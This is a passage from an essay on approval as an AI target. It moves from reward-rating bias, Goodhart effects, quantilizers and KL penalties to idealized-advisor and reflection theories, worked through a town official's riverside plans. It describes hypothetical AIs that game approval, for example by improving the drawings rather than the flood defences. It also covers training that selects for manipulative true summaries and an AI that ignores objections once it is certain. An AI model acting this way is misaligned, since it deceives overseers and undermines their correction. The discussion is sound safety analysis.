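0.4² + 0.3² = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25

If she averages 16 independent judgements of each plan, the variance of the noise falls from 0.16 to 0.01 and the total variance of the error to 0.10. The best of a million ordinary plans is then worth 4.64 instead of 4.35. Any number of further judgements would add only another 0.02. (Sixteen judgements in one afternoon wouldn't be independent, since she would remember her earlier answers.)

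A systematic error does harm only if it favours some plans over others. If the overseer overrates every plan by exactly one point, the ranking stays the same. Each of the four sources of divergence can produce both noise and errors that favour some plans.

| Source of divergence | What repeated judgements average out | What they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged consequences | Occasional slips in weighing the evidence | Neglect of small risks and too much attention to visible features |
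| Unstable preferences | Effects of wording and order, if these vary at random | Effects of a format that every question shares, such as scoring plans one at a time |
| Value uncertainty | Daily changes in her confidence | A hedge between two views, or constant overconfidence |
| Reflective disagreement | Lapses that depend on her mood | Blind spots and habitual excuses |

Some divergences don't fit in either column. If the official's values change between the ages of forty and fifty-five, there are two Vs, and the equation doesn't determine which one to use. If her values don't settle whether the boatyard matters more than forty homes, neither V nor E has an exact figure.

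Systematic errors are also predictable, so an AI can aim for them. Suppose it has ten hours to improve a plan. Each hour on flood defences adds 0.5 to both the plan's value and its approval, while each hour on the drawings adds 0.6 to its approval and nothing to its value. An AI that maximizes approval would spend all ten hours on the drawings, raising approval by 6 and value by 0, even though ten hours on the defences would raise both by 5. Good drawings and good defences can occur together in finished plans, but here the AI has to divide its time between them.

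### How wrong does a rating have to be?

In this last example, a small bias results in no flood defences at all. People disagree about whether small errors generally have such large effects. The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* starts from Yudkowsky's claim that raters make regular, predictable errors. The best predictor of their ratings will therefore predict the errors too, he argues, and perfectly maximizing those ratings would kill people. One speaker accepts that the ratings are biased but asks why a model that is slightly off, in a predictable direction, should be catastrophic.

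The other speaker replies that a proxy would be fine if it were only slightly off everywhere. This speaker worries that in many situations ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what people want, and that a powerful AI will bring such situations about. On this view, Goodhart's law is about generalization, meaning how the proxy behaves in new cases. The first speaker offers a counterexample. At twenty, he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day and so drifted towards easy books. Easy books are hardly a new kind of case, yet he got little of what he wanted from reading.

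Both can be right, because they address different errors. If every rating is within 0.1 of the plan's value, the highest-rated plan can be at most 0.2 worse than the best plan. The number of pages was never that close to what he wanted, even among the books he already owned. The official's case depends on how large her errors become among the plans an AI might find, and her record with ordinary plans is poor evidence of that.

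A commenter on the dialogue questions whether it makes sense to write the proxy as value plus an error. Any function can be written as an unrelated function plus an error if the error is defined as the difference between them, but that error isn't independent of value, and maximizing one function may do nothing for the other. The reply is that a model trained to match people's ratings isn't unrelated to what they value, and that the error term has a natural meaning when the ratings omit something people value or reward something they don't. This supports writing A = V + E for the official, but not assuming that her errors are independent, which made the first table so reassuring.

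The speakers agree that the problem would more or less disappear if raters were omniscient, though an AI might still end up wanting good ratings instead of the things the raters were rating. If the raters knew everything the AI knew but no more, the second speaker thinks that "maybe" the ratings would no longer be lethal. Training might still favour an AI that doesn't think about the effects of its plans people would dislike, and so has no knowledge of them to share.

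But an overseer who knew everything about the world could still give ratings that don't match their values. The dialogue mentions someone who spends 95% of a day at a theme park waiting in lines, but the lines take up only about 30% of his memory of the day. He experienced all of it, so his rating is off because of how he weighs what he knows. An official who ignores a 1% risk of a flooded hospital makes the same kind of mistake.

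### True statements and honest search

Search can exploit such mistakes even if no one lies. Suppose the AI writes a summary of each plan and every sentence is true. It could begin with the dry road, the new homes or the closure of the boatyard, and the official would react differently to each. If developers train the AI on her approval, they will reinforce the selection and order of true statements that convince her most often. This training selects for the summaries a skilled manipulator would write, even if the AI does not intend to persuade her.

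One could count this as manipulation, in which case perfect oversight excludes it. But any summary makes some of a reader's impressions more accurate and others less accurate. To avoid misleading the official about anything important, the AI has to know what is important, and that depends on her values. If "no manipulation" rules out misleading her about anything important, it assumes that the AI already has much of the knowledge her approval was supposed to provide. If it rules out only falsehoods and deliberate tricks, an honest AI can still bring her a bad plan.

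The plan could be bad because it lacks something the official would have insisted on if she had thought of it. King Midas knew that he ate with his hands, but he didn't think of this when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A plan can also be bad because of how it settles later questions. Suppose one plan builds the homes now and gives the rest of the riverside to a trust, which will study what residents want and then decide how to use the land. The official may approve because this sounds open-minded. But the trust's procedure might lead to a promenade whether the residents started out wanting boats, herons or quiet. Reaching the same answer in every case is suspicious when the answer ought to depend on what the residents wanted, though not when the question is factual, such as how high a flood will be.

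She may not be able to detect any of this by reading the plan more closely, since every statement in it is true. Knowing how the plan was selected would help her more. Her approval is better evidence of a plan's value if the plan is one of five that engineers drew up to stop the flooding than if an AI ranked a million plans by her likely reaction and showed her the top one. Under perfect oversight, she would know how the plan was selected and could rate it lower if it came from the AI's ranking.

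### Aiming at the rating

Critics of approval-directed agents go further and conclude that no AI should have high ratings as its goal. Suppose one apprentice at the boatyard wants to build sound boats, and another wants the foreman to rate his boats as sound. At first they do much the same work. As they become more skilled, the first builds better boats, while the second learns what impresses the foreman, which may include varnish over a cracked plank. The first apprentice can also misjudge a plank, but he has no reason to look for planks that he will misjudge.

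In Demski's arrangement, the agent submits each plan to the judge as he is now, so it still has an incentive to find plans that he already overrates. A wiser judge would help only as long as the AI could not find plans that exploited the wiser judge's errors. The critics concede that the danger is smaller when an agent has few options. An AI that chooses among four buttons has much less room to exploit a judge than one that can propose any three paragraphs of English.

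Defenders of ratings reply that developers have to train an AI to want sound boats, usually by evaluating what it does, and the result may be slightly wrong. An AI that wanted boats to pass a particular leak test would pursue that goal as hard as another AI pursues ratings, and would find boats that pass the test but sink. Ratings also help an overseer who is unsure of her values, because she can give the highest rating to a plan that helps her think. Christiano proposed approval-direction partly to avoid committing an AI to a goal its designers had got wrong.

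Giving an AI its own goal therefore moves the problem to an earlier stage. The critics still have a point about what happens afterwards. An AI that cares about sound boats has a reason to check whether its idea of soundness is faulty, while one that cares only about the foreman's rating has a reason to check only if he rewards it for doing so. This helps only if training has given the AI roughly the right goal.

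### Searching less

If the harm comes from searching too hard, developers could have the AI search less. Arbital calls this mild optimization. One version, known as a quantilizer, picks at random from the best-rated few per cent of ordinary options instead of taking the winner. In the riverside model, picking at random from the top 1% has these results:

| Population of plans | Highest-rated of a million | Random pick from the top 1% |
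|---|---|---|
| No strange plans | 4.35 | 2.38 |
| 1% strange plans | 0.76 | 1.8 |

Picking at random from the top 1% loses nearly half the value if the official's errors are well behaved, but more than doubles the value if they aren't. It still carries some risk, because about 30% of the plans in the top 1% are strange. Repeating the pick also makes the selection less mild. If the AI refines a plan in three stages and picks from the top 1% at each, the result can be as rare as one plan in a million.

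Showing the official only two or three plans doesn't by itself limit the search for plans that win approval. While two plans that an engineer thought of quickly have been through little selection, an AI that has learned from millions of approvals may offer two that were already selected to win approval.

RLHF limits search in its own way, by penalising a model for moving far from the original model's behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the two models are to produce the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model could answer as before 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise give an answer whose reward is 10,000 too high. Its average reward would rise by about 10, but its average behaviour would barely change, provided the original model wasn't too unlikely to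 give such answers. Its answers would be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that current models do this. With light-tailed, independent errors, the penalty can work as intended.

### Correcting the errors later

Developers can also correct errors as they find them. Once a few towns have regretted living on rafts, developers can give less weight to approval of such plans, and the wide search becomes useful again. Some errors can be found and corrected before training. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) uses one language model to suggest undesirable preferences that a reward model might have, measures how strong they are, and then has another model refine the suggestions. This can help correct a model of people's approval, but it doesn't correct mistakes in what people approve of.

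Correction is selective too. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* describes how raters penalize the misrepresentations they catch and reinforce those they miss, which can gradually train an AI to misrepresent things in ways they don't catch. Perfect oversight would expose a false claim about the quay, but not necessarily the official's habit of ignoring small risks. Collecting her verdict after the outcome, as in the hindsight training of Liang and colleagues, would often reinforce that habit, because risky barriers usually work.

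The overseer could also ask an honest AI which plans she would regret. If the AI can predict this, its answers would help her considerably, and under perfect oversight she would have them anyway. But if the AI then searches for the plan she is least likely to regret, lack of regret becomes a new proxy for her values, and the search will favour plans that make her content with a bad result.

According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies. It gives the example of an AI that maximizes smiles by filling the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, which would contain almost no happiness. An AI that maximized people's happiness, however, would create a world with more smiles than usual. Similarly, the official would probably approve of the riverside plan that is best by her own values, even if she would approve of some worse plan more. Developers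 could therefore require her approval and then choose among the approved plans on other grounds.

An AI could treat the official's approval as evidence about her values, stay unsure how good that evidence is, and avoid plans where it might be badly wrong. Arbital replies that developers would still have to define what the AI is unsure about. While the AI is unsure, it is cautious and listens when people object. As it learns more, it can become certain about whatever the developers defined, even if they defined the wrong thing. Suppose they define the official's values as whatever she would approve of after studying the file for a week. Once the AI can predict that verdict exactly, it has no reason to listen if she objects on the eighth day.

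## Approval by a fully informed version of the overseer

An AI that treats the official's values as whatever she would approve of after a week with the file will get them wrong if she misses something that week. One could instead define her values by what she would approve of if she missed nothing. This is a form of idealized approval, the approval she would give under better conditions. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a similar definition in 1874, in which a person's good is what she would desire if she could foresee exactly how it would turn out and feel.

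### An impartial observer and a personal adviser

Roderick Firth's version, from 1952, is about right and wrong. He proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer meets six conditions:

- she knows every fact except moral ones
- she can imagine all these facts vividly, which Firth called omnipercipience
- she takes no special interest in any particular person or thing
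- she has no emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy
- she is consistent
- she is otherwise a normal person

Firth left moral facts out of what the observer knows because the definition would be circular if she had to know what was right before approving of it.

An ideal observer wouldn't sign a plan just to spare a colleague's feelings, or favour the boatyard because a friend once worked there. But the official may love this river in particular, and the observer can't, so the observer could judge well what is fair to the town and still misjudge what the official values. Two observers might also disagree, since normal people differ in many ways that the other five conditions don't remove.

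Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what they would want their actual self to want if they knew everything about themselves and their circumstances, vividly, and made no mistakes in reasoning. His example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear liquids instead. Railton adds that facts about Lonnie's body and situation explain this preference.

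Railton's account needs some adjustment for an overseer, because she isn't choosing what would be best for herself. Her informed self might want her to sign whichever plan would get her promoted. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that it is hard to say which of a person's informed desires bear on her own well-being, and that theories about what a person has reason to do usually count all of them. For the official, it makes sense to count everything she cares about, including the town. Her values then favour the plan her fully informed self would want her to approve.

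### What full information would remove

Perfect oversight gives the official everything the AI knows about a plan. Her adviser knows much more, including how each plan would turn out, what it would be like to live with, and where the official's motives come from. The adviser would make almost no mistakes about consequences. She has worked out that the quay will flood the road, and she knows how soon people will stop noticing the promenade. She would also catch mistakes that perfect oversight might miss, such as Betty's about the source of her passion for a cause.

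Full information would mostly leave unstable preferences unstable. In the disease problem, the adviser would know both descriptions and how each one sways her. Railton could call her switch between the programmes a mistake in reasoning, but we still wouldn't know which answer to give up. If she forms a preference only when someone asks her, she had no earlier preference for the information to reveal.

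Uncertainty about values would also remain, because the adviser's extra facts are not moral facts. The doctor with one dose of a drug could know exactly what a chimpanzee feels and still not know how much those feelings matter.

Full information would remove the reflective disagreement that comes from missing facts, but not all of it. Giovanni holds three views about drowning children and expensive suits that can't all be true, yet he isn't missing any fact about children or suits. An adviser who made no mistakes in reasoning would drop one of the views, but Railton's definition doesn't determine which. *On the limits of idealized values* suggests that idealization may appeal to people partly because they confuse it with the more familiar practice of correcting people's mistakes about how to get what they already want.

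### Wants that suit only the informed

Becoming fully informed would change the official, so what she would want then might not suit her as she is now. Robert Shope (1978) used the term "conditional fallacy" for the general mistake of defining something by what would happen under a certain condition, while overlooking that the condition would change the thing itself. Suppose someone defines a silent room as one where, if you asked aloud whether there was any noise, the correct answer would be no. No room could be silent under this definition, because asking makes a noise.

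*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. She would benefit from looking up when the film starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. If value depended only on what her informed self wants, looking up the time would have no value for her. By the same standard, the official would have no reason to read the file.

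Railton's account avoids this by asking what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want. Michael Smith made a similar point with Watson's angry squash player. If the player were calm, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but if he tried that while angry, he might hit him. So his calm self would advise him to leave the court, which is good advice even though the calm self wouldn't need to leave.

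This only partly solves the problem. The adviser might want the filmgoer to save herself the trouble of checking and still turn up at exactly the right time, which the filmgoer could do only by luck. The same difficulty affects decisions about risk. The barrier has a 1% chance of jamming and flooding the hospital. The adviser knows whether it will jam, so there is a 99% chance that she would want the official to approve it. An AI that picked the plan the official's adviser would most probably endorse would therefore pick the barrier, although raising the road is the better choice given the risk.

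The AI could avoid this by predicting how strongly the adviser would favour each plan and averaging the results. But if the town builds the barrier and it works, the theory still implies that the official was right to approve it, and that a cautious official who chose the road was wrong. One could limit the adviser to what the AI knows when the official signs. Christiano's overseer has this limit, which makes sense for choices under risk. But the adviser would then not be fully informed, and would know how it feels to live by the promenade only if the AI did.

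The fully informed adviser may also be badly placed to care about the person she advises. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994), which calls the whole approach unworkable, argues that someone who has known a nearly perfect existence might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

One commenter on the 2013 post, apparently Yudkowsky, suspects that this is an effect of comparison. People tend to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. Suppose the adviser's own life is worth 100, being dead is worth 0, and she counts each lost point 2.25 times. She would then rate an ordinary life worth 50 at

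100 − 2.25 × 50 = −12.5

which is worse than death. The commenter's remedy is an adviser who judges each life by what it contains, without measuring the distance from her own. That seems right, but it changes how the adviser evaluates things as well as what she knows. Another commenter thinks that the adviser would want to raise her ordinary self to her own level instead of killing her. This is a kinder conclusion, though it doesn't help an official choose between two riversides.

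### Comparing lives from the inside

The adviser has to know what every option would be like. For large choices, this means comparing whole lives that a person could lead. Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt that anyone could do this. Sobel argues this by examining the ways the adviser might get the information.

She could learn about each life from a report instead of living it, but the report would have to convey what the life is like, and Sobel holds that a person has to experience some lives to judge them. Paul's vampires are an extreme case. In a 2006 thesis, the philosopher Anton Tupa replies that an adviser could judge a life flawlessly from facts about it, without adopting the outlook of the person living it. He doubts that knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. His doubt may be too hasty, since people often decide that they dislike something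 by finding out what it is like. But they also reject many lives that they have never tried.

The adviser could instead live the lives one after another, but then each life would affect how she experiences the next. In Sobel's example, after a few lives she could no longer find out what a first kiss is like, because she would remember earlier ones. The order of the lives would also matter. Ten lives can be lived in 3,628,800 different orders, and the idea of full information gives no reason to prefer one of them.

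To avoid this, the adviser could forget each life before she starts the next and get all her memories back at the end. This is Sobel's amnesia version, which he thinks is the most plausible of the three. But remembering a life is different from living it. Suppose she was a contented boatbuilder in one life and never wondered about living anywhere else. When that memory returns, she also remembers being a surgeon and a nun, and the boatbuilder's contentment may look like a lack of imagination. Sobel adds that the sudden return of so many lives might drive her mad. One could require her to stay sane, but perhaps anyone enough like the official to speak for her would go mad.

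Rosati's objection concerns the adviser's character. Some lives make sense only to a certain kind of person: you need some sympathy to appreciate a life of close attention to other people's feelings, but may need very little to appreciate one of cheerful indifference to them. An adviser who kept the official's character would therefore fail to appreciate some of the lives, while one who could take on any character might have none of her own from which to prefer one life to another. A critic could fairly ask for more proof that no adviser could appreciate every life and keep her own character, since novelists and actors can understand very different people without losing their own personalities. Their understanding is imperfect, however, and the theory requires full appreciation.

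Even if the adviser can exist, it isn't obvious that the official should listen to her. Rosati argues that the theory can't properly address what kind of person to be, because it identifies someone with her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are themselves part of her motives. If the official wants to become more patient, the adviser starts with that wish as well as the impatience. This brings the official's ideals into the theory but leaves open how the adviser should weigh an ideal against the motives it condemns.

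One person might also have several advisers. The informed self of the official at forty may advise her differently from the informed self at fifty-five, and Sobel sees no principled way to choose between them or add up their preferences. Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a parliament, an idea they take from Nick Bostrom, in which many versions of a person vote and trade with one another. They think this would tell people something about what they value, even if it can't define value. A commenter wonders why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody regards it as the final answer to disagreements between people. Muehlhauser and crazy88 also point out that insane versions would hold a majority if most possible lives drove the person insane.

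How much these objections matter depends on how accurate the adviser has to be. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument, identifies a premise that the adviser must never err in judging lives, and argues that this requirement would rule out every moral theory. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can determine every interesting fact about what a program will do. So if somebody builds a bomb that goes off when a certain program stops running, an agent following any moral theory might be unable to work out what to do. Without the premise, the adviser can have gaps in her knowledge. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis the outline describes, would have her compare lives in pairs, and accepts that the ranking will be rough, as people do when they compare flavours of ice cream.

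One could also conclude that some lives can't be ranked exactly. If some informed versions of the official recommend the boatbuilder's life and others recommend the surgeon's, perhaps neither life is better for her, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

I think these replies succeed for most practical purposes. The official comparing two riversides doesn't need to know what it is like to be a nun. But an adviser whose estimates are rough can settle only clear cases. If the adviser's estimate of each plan could be off by as much as 1 point, she can be sure that a 3-point lead is real but not that a 1-point lead is, and overseers mostly need help with close decisions. The plan will also shape thousands of residents' lives, and an adviser who has to know what each life is like for the person living it faces Sobel's problem for every resident.

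### How to tell someone everything

The adviser may react differently to the same facts depending on how they are presented. Richard Brandt gave an account closely related to Railton's in 1979. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant information. David Velleman objected in 1988 that a story, a diagram and a photograph can represent the same facts, yet each may move a person differently. Don Loeb raised a similar worry in 1995.

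A chart of flood depths at the riverside and a film of a family there carrying furniture upstairs could both be accurate, yet the official might approve of the higher road after seeing the film and the cheaper one after seeing the chart. Choosing the most vivid version wouldn't resolve this, because a film about the families waiting for homes could be just as vivid and lead the official to approve of the cheaper road.

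A defender can give the adviser both films and the chart. That removes the bias from seeing only one, but she still has to see them in some order, and the combination is itself a way of presenting the facts. The defender could also say that a perfect adviser wouldn't be sensitive to order or format. *Against utilitarianism* makes this reply to both Sobel and Loeb, arguing that they treat human weaknesses as if every possible mind had to share them, when human psychology is only one of the many kinds that physics allows.

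This reply makes the adviser more plausible but harder to recognize as the official. *On the limits of idealized values* imagines galaxy Joe, a fully informed version of its author with a brain the size of a galaxy. His ideal world contains tiny machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns, and he can't explain the appeal in words an ordinary person would understand. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. When the ordinary Joe feels drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, galaxy Joe says this would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or the information may have given him tastes unrelated to ordinary Joe's.

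A defender therefore has to decide how similar the adviser's mind should be to the official's. If it is too similar, the order of the films will sway the adviser, and if it is too different, the official has little reason to care what the adviser wants. There may be a good compromise, but someone would have to choose it, and information alone isn't enough to make that choice.

Loeb also asks which information should count. If only what current science can supply counts, then what is good for a person changes whenever new research is published, even if nothing about her has changed. If all information counts, learning it might take many lifetimes.

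### Why improve an attitude that can't be mistaken?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) sets these practical problems aside. He grants for the sake of argument that the adviser can exist and that she gives all the right answers, and asks what entitles the theory to consult her. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. On these theories, a person's attitudes make things valuable for her. They don't detect a value that was already there.
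2. A theory that counts only her improved attitudes needs a reason to prefer them to her actual ones.
3. The natural reason to improve a judge is to make her better at detecting a fact that doesn't depend on her.
4. By the first premise, there is no such fact about value.
5. The other reasons that people have offered also fail.

He concludes that the theories have no good reason to idealize.

The third premise rests on an analogy with a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch and a weak battery could make the watch wrong. But suppose your watch determined the time, so that it was noon whenever the hands pointed to noon. Then the watch could never be wrong, and you would no longer have this reason to check the battery.

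Enoch considers several other reasons under the fifth premise. One is that idealized attitudes fit our judgements about what is good better than actual ones do. He replies that many theories could be made to fit, and that a good theory needs something else in its favour. Another, which Sobel credits to David Lewis, is that people already defer to better-informed attitudes in everyday life. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that better conditions help them detect independent truths about value. He concedes that his argument is weaker against someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel observes that this is a large concession, since Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

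Enoch also thinks that the motive behind these theories favours actual attitudes. Railton didn't want a person's good to be alien to her, and Enoch thinks only what she actually wants is sure to meet that condition. Yet a theory that relies on actual wants has terrible implications, such as that drinking a glass of bleach is good for you if you want to drink it because you think it is water. If he is right, these theories can't have both sensible implications and a good rationale.

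Sobel replies that the idealization has to get right what the option would really be like, which is an independent fact and not a fact about value. Suppose you want to find out which ice cream someone likes best. You would have her clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case her toothpaste spoils the first. You can design this test without any idea of which flavour she ought to prefer. It is meant to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and her preference then determines the answer.

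On this view, information matters because a desire that depends on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing. Someone who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, but would stop if she knew how badly they got on, wants a marriage that isn't available. People draw the same distinction when they say "I didn't really want that". Sobel adds that anyone who wanted to rig a theory to produce convenient answers would be unlikely to choose a fully informed adviser, because it is hard to know what she would say.

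He also denies that people's actual wants start with a stronger claim to determine what is good for them. If you have never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it, the suggestion that it would be good for you doesn't seem alien. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd for them to reject the advice because they don't yet have the desires it would produce. People can also feel alienated from desires they already have, as Harriet does when she wishes to be rid of her sadistic desire.

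A sceptic could say that the ice cream test only tells the taster how to get a flavour she enjoys, which is what she wanted all along. Donald Hubin built a theory on this idea. It counts only what people actually desire for its own sake, and uses information to find the means. Lonnie's case fits the theory easily, since he wanted to feel better before anyone told him about dehydration. Sobel points out that this doesn't help Enoch, who thinks Hubin must also justify counting some actual desires and not others.

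Enoch answered Sobel in turn, and his title, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, makes his opinion clear.

Sobel's reply seems to me a good defence of giving the adviser accurate information, but many idealizing theories need a broader defence. It gives no reason to make her calmer, kinder or more consistent, except where this helps her see the options as they are. Ernesto, trapped under the boulder, may know exactly what it would be like to lose his hand and what it would be like to die. If he still can't bring himself to cut, a better forecast won't change his mind, and we need some other reason to think he should listen to his calmer self. Sobel also says that his rationale fails to support an idealization to the extent that it can't deliver an accurate forecast, and his own earlier paper argued that no idealization could do this for whole lives. He still regards informed-desire theories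 as the most plausible accounts of well-being available, despite serious unanswered objections.

Enoch's argument is also limited to theories on which the adviser's attitudes make things valuable. It doesn't apply to someone who consults her only as good evidence of what is valuable, as one might consult a well-maintained watch for the time.

### What the official could learn from her

Suppose the official could ask her fully informed self whether to approve the new quay before signing, and the answer is no, because the quay will flood the road. She already wanted a dry road, so she can check this advice against what she cares about and doesn't have to take her informed self's authority on trust. The same applies to advice about whether the barrier will jam, how residents will feel about the promenade after five years, and whether her attachment to the boatyard would outlast a friend's leaving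 it.

She then asks about plan X, the marina on the mudflats. When she was 60% confident that only residents count, she approved the modest plan Y instead. Perhaps her informed self knows so much about herons that her confidence has risen to 90%. At that level the marina is the better choice, so her informed self would want the official to approve it.

A fully informed version of the official might know everything about herons and still be 60% confident, if the official's doubt was about something else. She would then recommend Y for the same reasons the official did. Her endorsement would be the same hedge as the official's signature, though it would sound more authoritative.

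Finally, the official asks whether the boatyard matters more than forty homes, and her informed self says that it does. If the reason is that the boatbuilders would never find such work again, the official has learned a fact and can weigh it herself. But the reason may be that anyone who vividly imagined both futures from every side would come to care more about the boatyard. In that case, the official can't tell whether the information revealed her values or replaced them. The same exercise may have led her deputy's informed self to care more about the homes.

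## Approval as the outcome of a process of reflection

The official couldn't tell whether full information had revealed her values or replaced them, partly because nobody had specified how she would come to think like her informed self. Some proposals do specify a process of reflection. It starts with people as they are, and whatever they would approve of at the end is the standard. The official then needs a reason to trust the process, but she doesn't need an ideal judge.

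### Four processes

The most familiar such process is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgements about particular cases and some general principles, looks for conflicts between them, and revises whichever she is less sure of until they all fit together. Suppose the official holds that a town should build wherever it can house the most people, but is sure it would be wrong to pull down the medieval church for flats. She could make an exception for things that nobody can replace, but she would then have to ask whether the boatyard is one of them.

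In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a process of reflection for the whole of humanity as the goal of a superintelligent AI. He distinguishes what a person decides from the person's volition. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is to have box B. But if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, he would need years of learning before he could say how one should work, and he would have to answer moral questions that he can't yet ask.

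Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. An AI following CEV acts on these wishes only where they agree. Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about the people we wished we were with Fred, who decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

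He suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish:

| Measure | Meaning | At the riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is | Reflection leads the official to the boatyard half the time and to the homes half the time |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | She would complain about whichever plan she got |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to her present self | Her later self wants a riverside that she finds incomprehensible |

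Spread and distance should make the AI much more reluctant to bring things about than to prevent them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess.

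In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a goal precisely enough for a machine. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes it, the proposal starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and a specified environment, and uses them to find a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is. The simulated person has powerful resources and as much time as she needs, and the AI adopts whatever values she eventually settles on. Christiano didn't think this was an adequate way to control AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

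*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves all the details of extrapolation to simulated people. It favors an approach in which researchers work out how people make decisions and then idealize that procedure by its own criteria. The objection describes the proposal correctly, but Christiano left out the details so that someone with more time could do the philosophy.

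In a later scheme of Christiano's, known as HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, who can consult further copies. Suppose the official has a week and can put questions to ten copies. Each copy also has a week and can ask ten more, down to a third level. The total is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 weeks of work

or about 21 years, though nobody has thought for longer than a week. The copies share her habits, however. If she reads appendices carelessly, so do the other 1,110.

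| Process | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | One person's judgements and principles | A consistent set of both |
| CEV | An AI's knowledge of people's minds and of the world | The wishes on which humanity would agree, including what program should replace this one |
| Christiano's 2012 formalization | A model of one brain and an environment for it | A utility function |
| People consulting copies | A question and a person with limited time | An answer |

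### What would make a process the right one?

*On the limits of idealized values* contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with "maximize paperclips" written in a particular place in its code. Anyone who made Clippy more intelligent could check there that its goal hadn't changed. People's values aren't written down this way. If the official's values are defined as whatever a process of reflection produces, nobody can reject a process for changing her values.

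Some processes are clearly bad ways to work out what a person values. A blow to the head can change what someone cares about, and Yudkowsky jokes about a process that imagines a person replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. Carlsmith finds problems with three ways of justifying the choice of one process over another: ignoring the person's attitudes, appealing to her actual attitudes, and appealing to the attitudes she would have after reflection.

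### Ignoring the person's attitudes

The best candidate for a process of reflection that suits everyone is giving a person full information. If no truth about value exists independently of that person, then once she knows all the ordinary facts, she has nothing more to learn from the world and no reason to wait for new information before deciding.

But she still has to decide, and the facts don't determine how. Suppose the official is using reflective equilibrium and has firm opinions about ten cases. A single principle, to house as many people as possible, fits eight of them. A set of four principles fits all ten, and it protects the boatyard. If she gives one point for each case that fits and takes off c points for each principle, the scores are

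one principle: 8 − c

four principles: 10 − 4c

The single principle wins if c is greater than about 0.67. A scientist with a similar choice between theories could test which value of c gives the best predictions, but the official has no predictions to check. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that she use whatever balance works in subjects with right answers, like physics, but he sees no reason why she should. Simplicity may help physicists because the truth about physics is often simple, but here, by assumption, there is no independent truth.

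The order in which people learn things may also affect the values they end up with. In Carlsmith's example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware. You move there with her, read Seneca, and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else first, you could have ended up with different values, even if you eventually read all the same books. Similarly, an official who spends her first month of reflection with the boatbuilders may later interpret the housing figures as the boatbuilders do.

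The mind that results from reflection may also be too strange for its approval to represent the overseer's values. Carlsmith imagines a galaxy-brained version of himself who prefers patterns of light to happy puppies. That version has full information and grew out of his own psychology. But one could also start with a dog and build a mind the size of a galaxy, and nobody would consult that mind's preferences when deciding whether to put down an old dog. Many people want to be better informed, which may be why their case is different. That answer is sensible, but it appeals to their attitudes, which this kind of justification was supposed to ignore.

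### Appealing to actual attitudes

Suppose the right process for the official is the one she already favours. She likes to hear both sides, sleep on a decision, and imagine how it will affect the people who lose out.

However, the overseer may not have one settled view of how to reflect. She might trust long discussion most if asked in spring, but her first reaction if asked in winter. Carlsmith worries that such answers could depend on the weather or what someone had for breakfast. To resolve this conflict by reflection, she would first have to decide how to reflect.

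This approach also gives her opinions about reflection priority over everything else she cares about. If she values consistency, and being consistent means giving up the boatyard, she has to give it up even if she cares more about the boatyard than about consistency. People sometimes start to doubt a method because it would make them give up something they cherish. But if her present opinion of the method defines the standard, she can't be wrong about the method.

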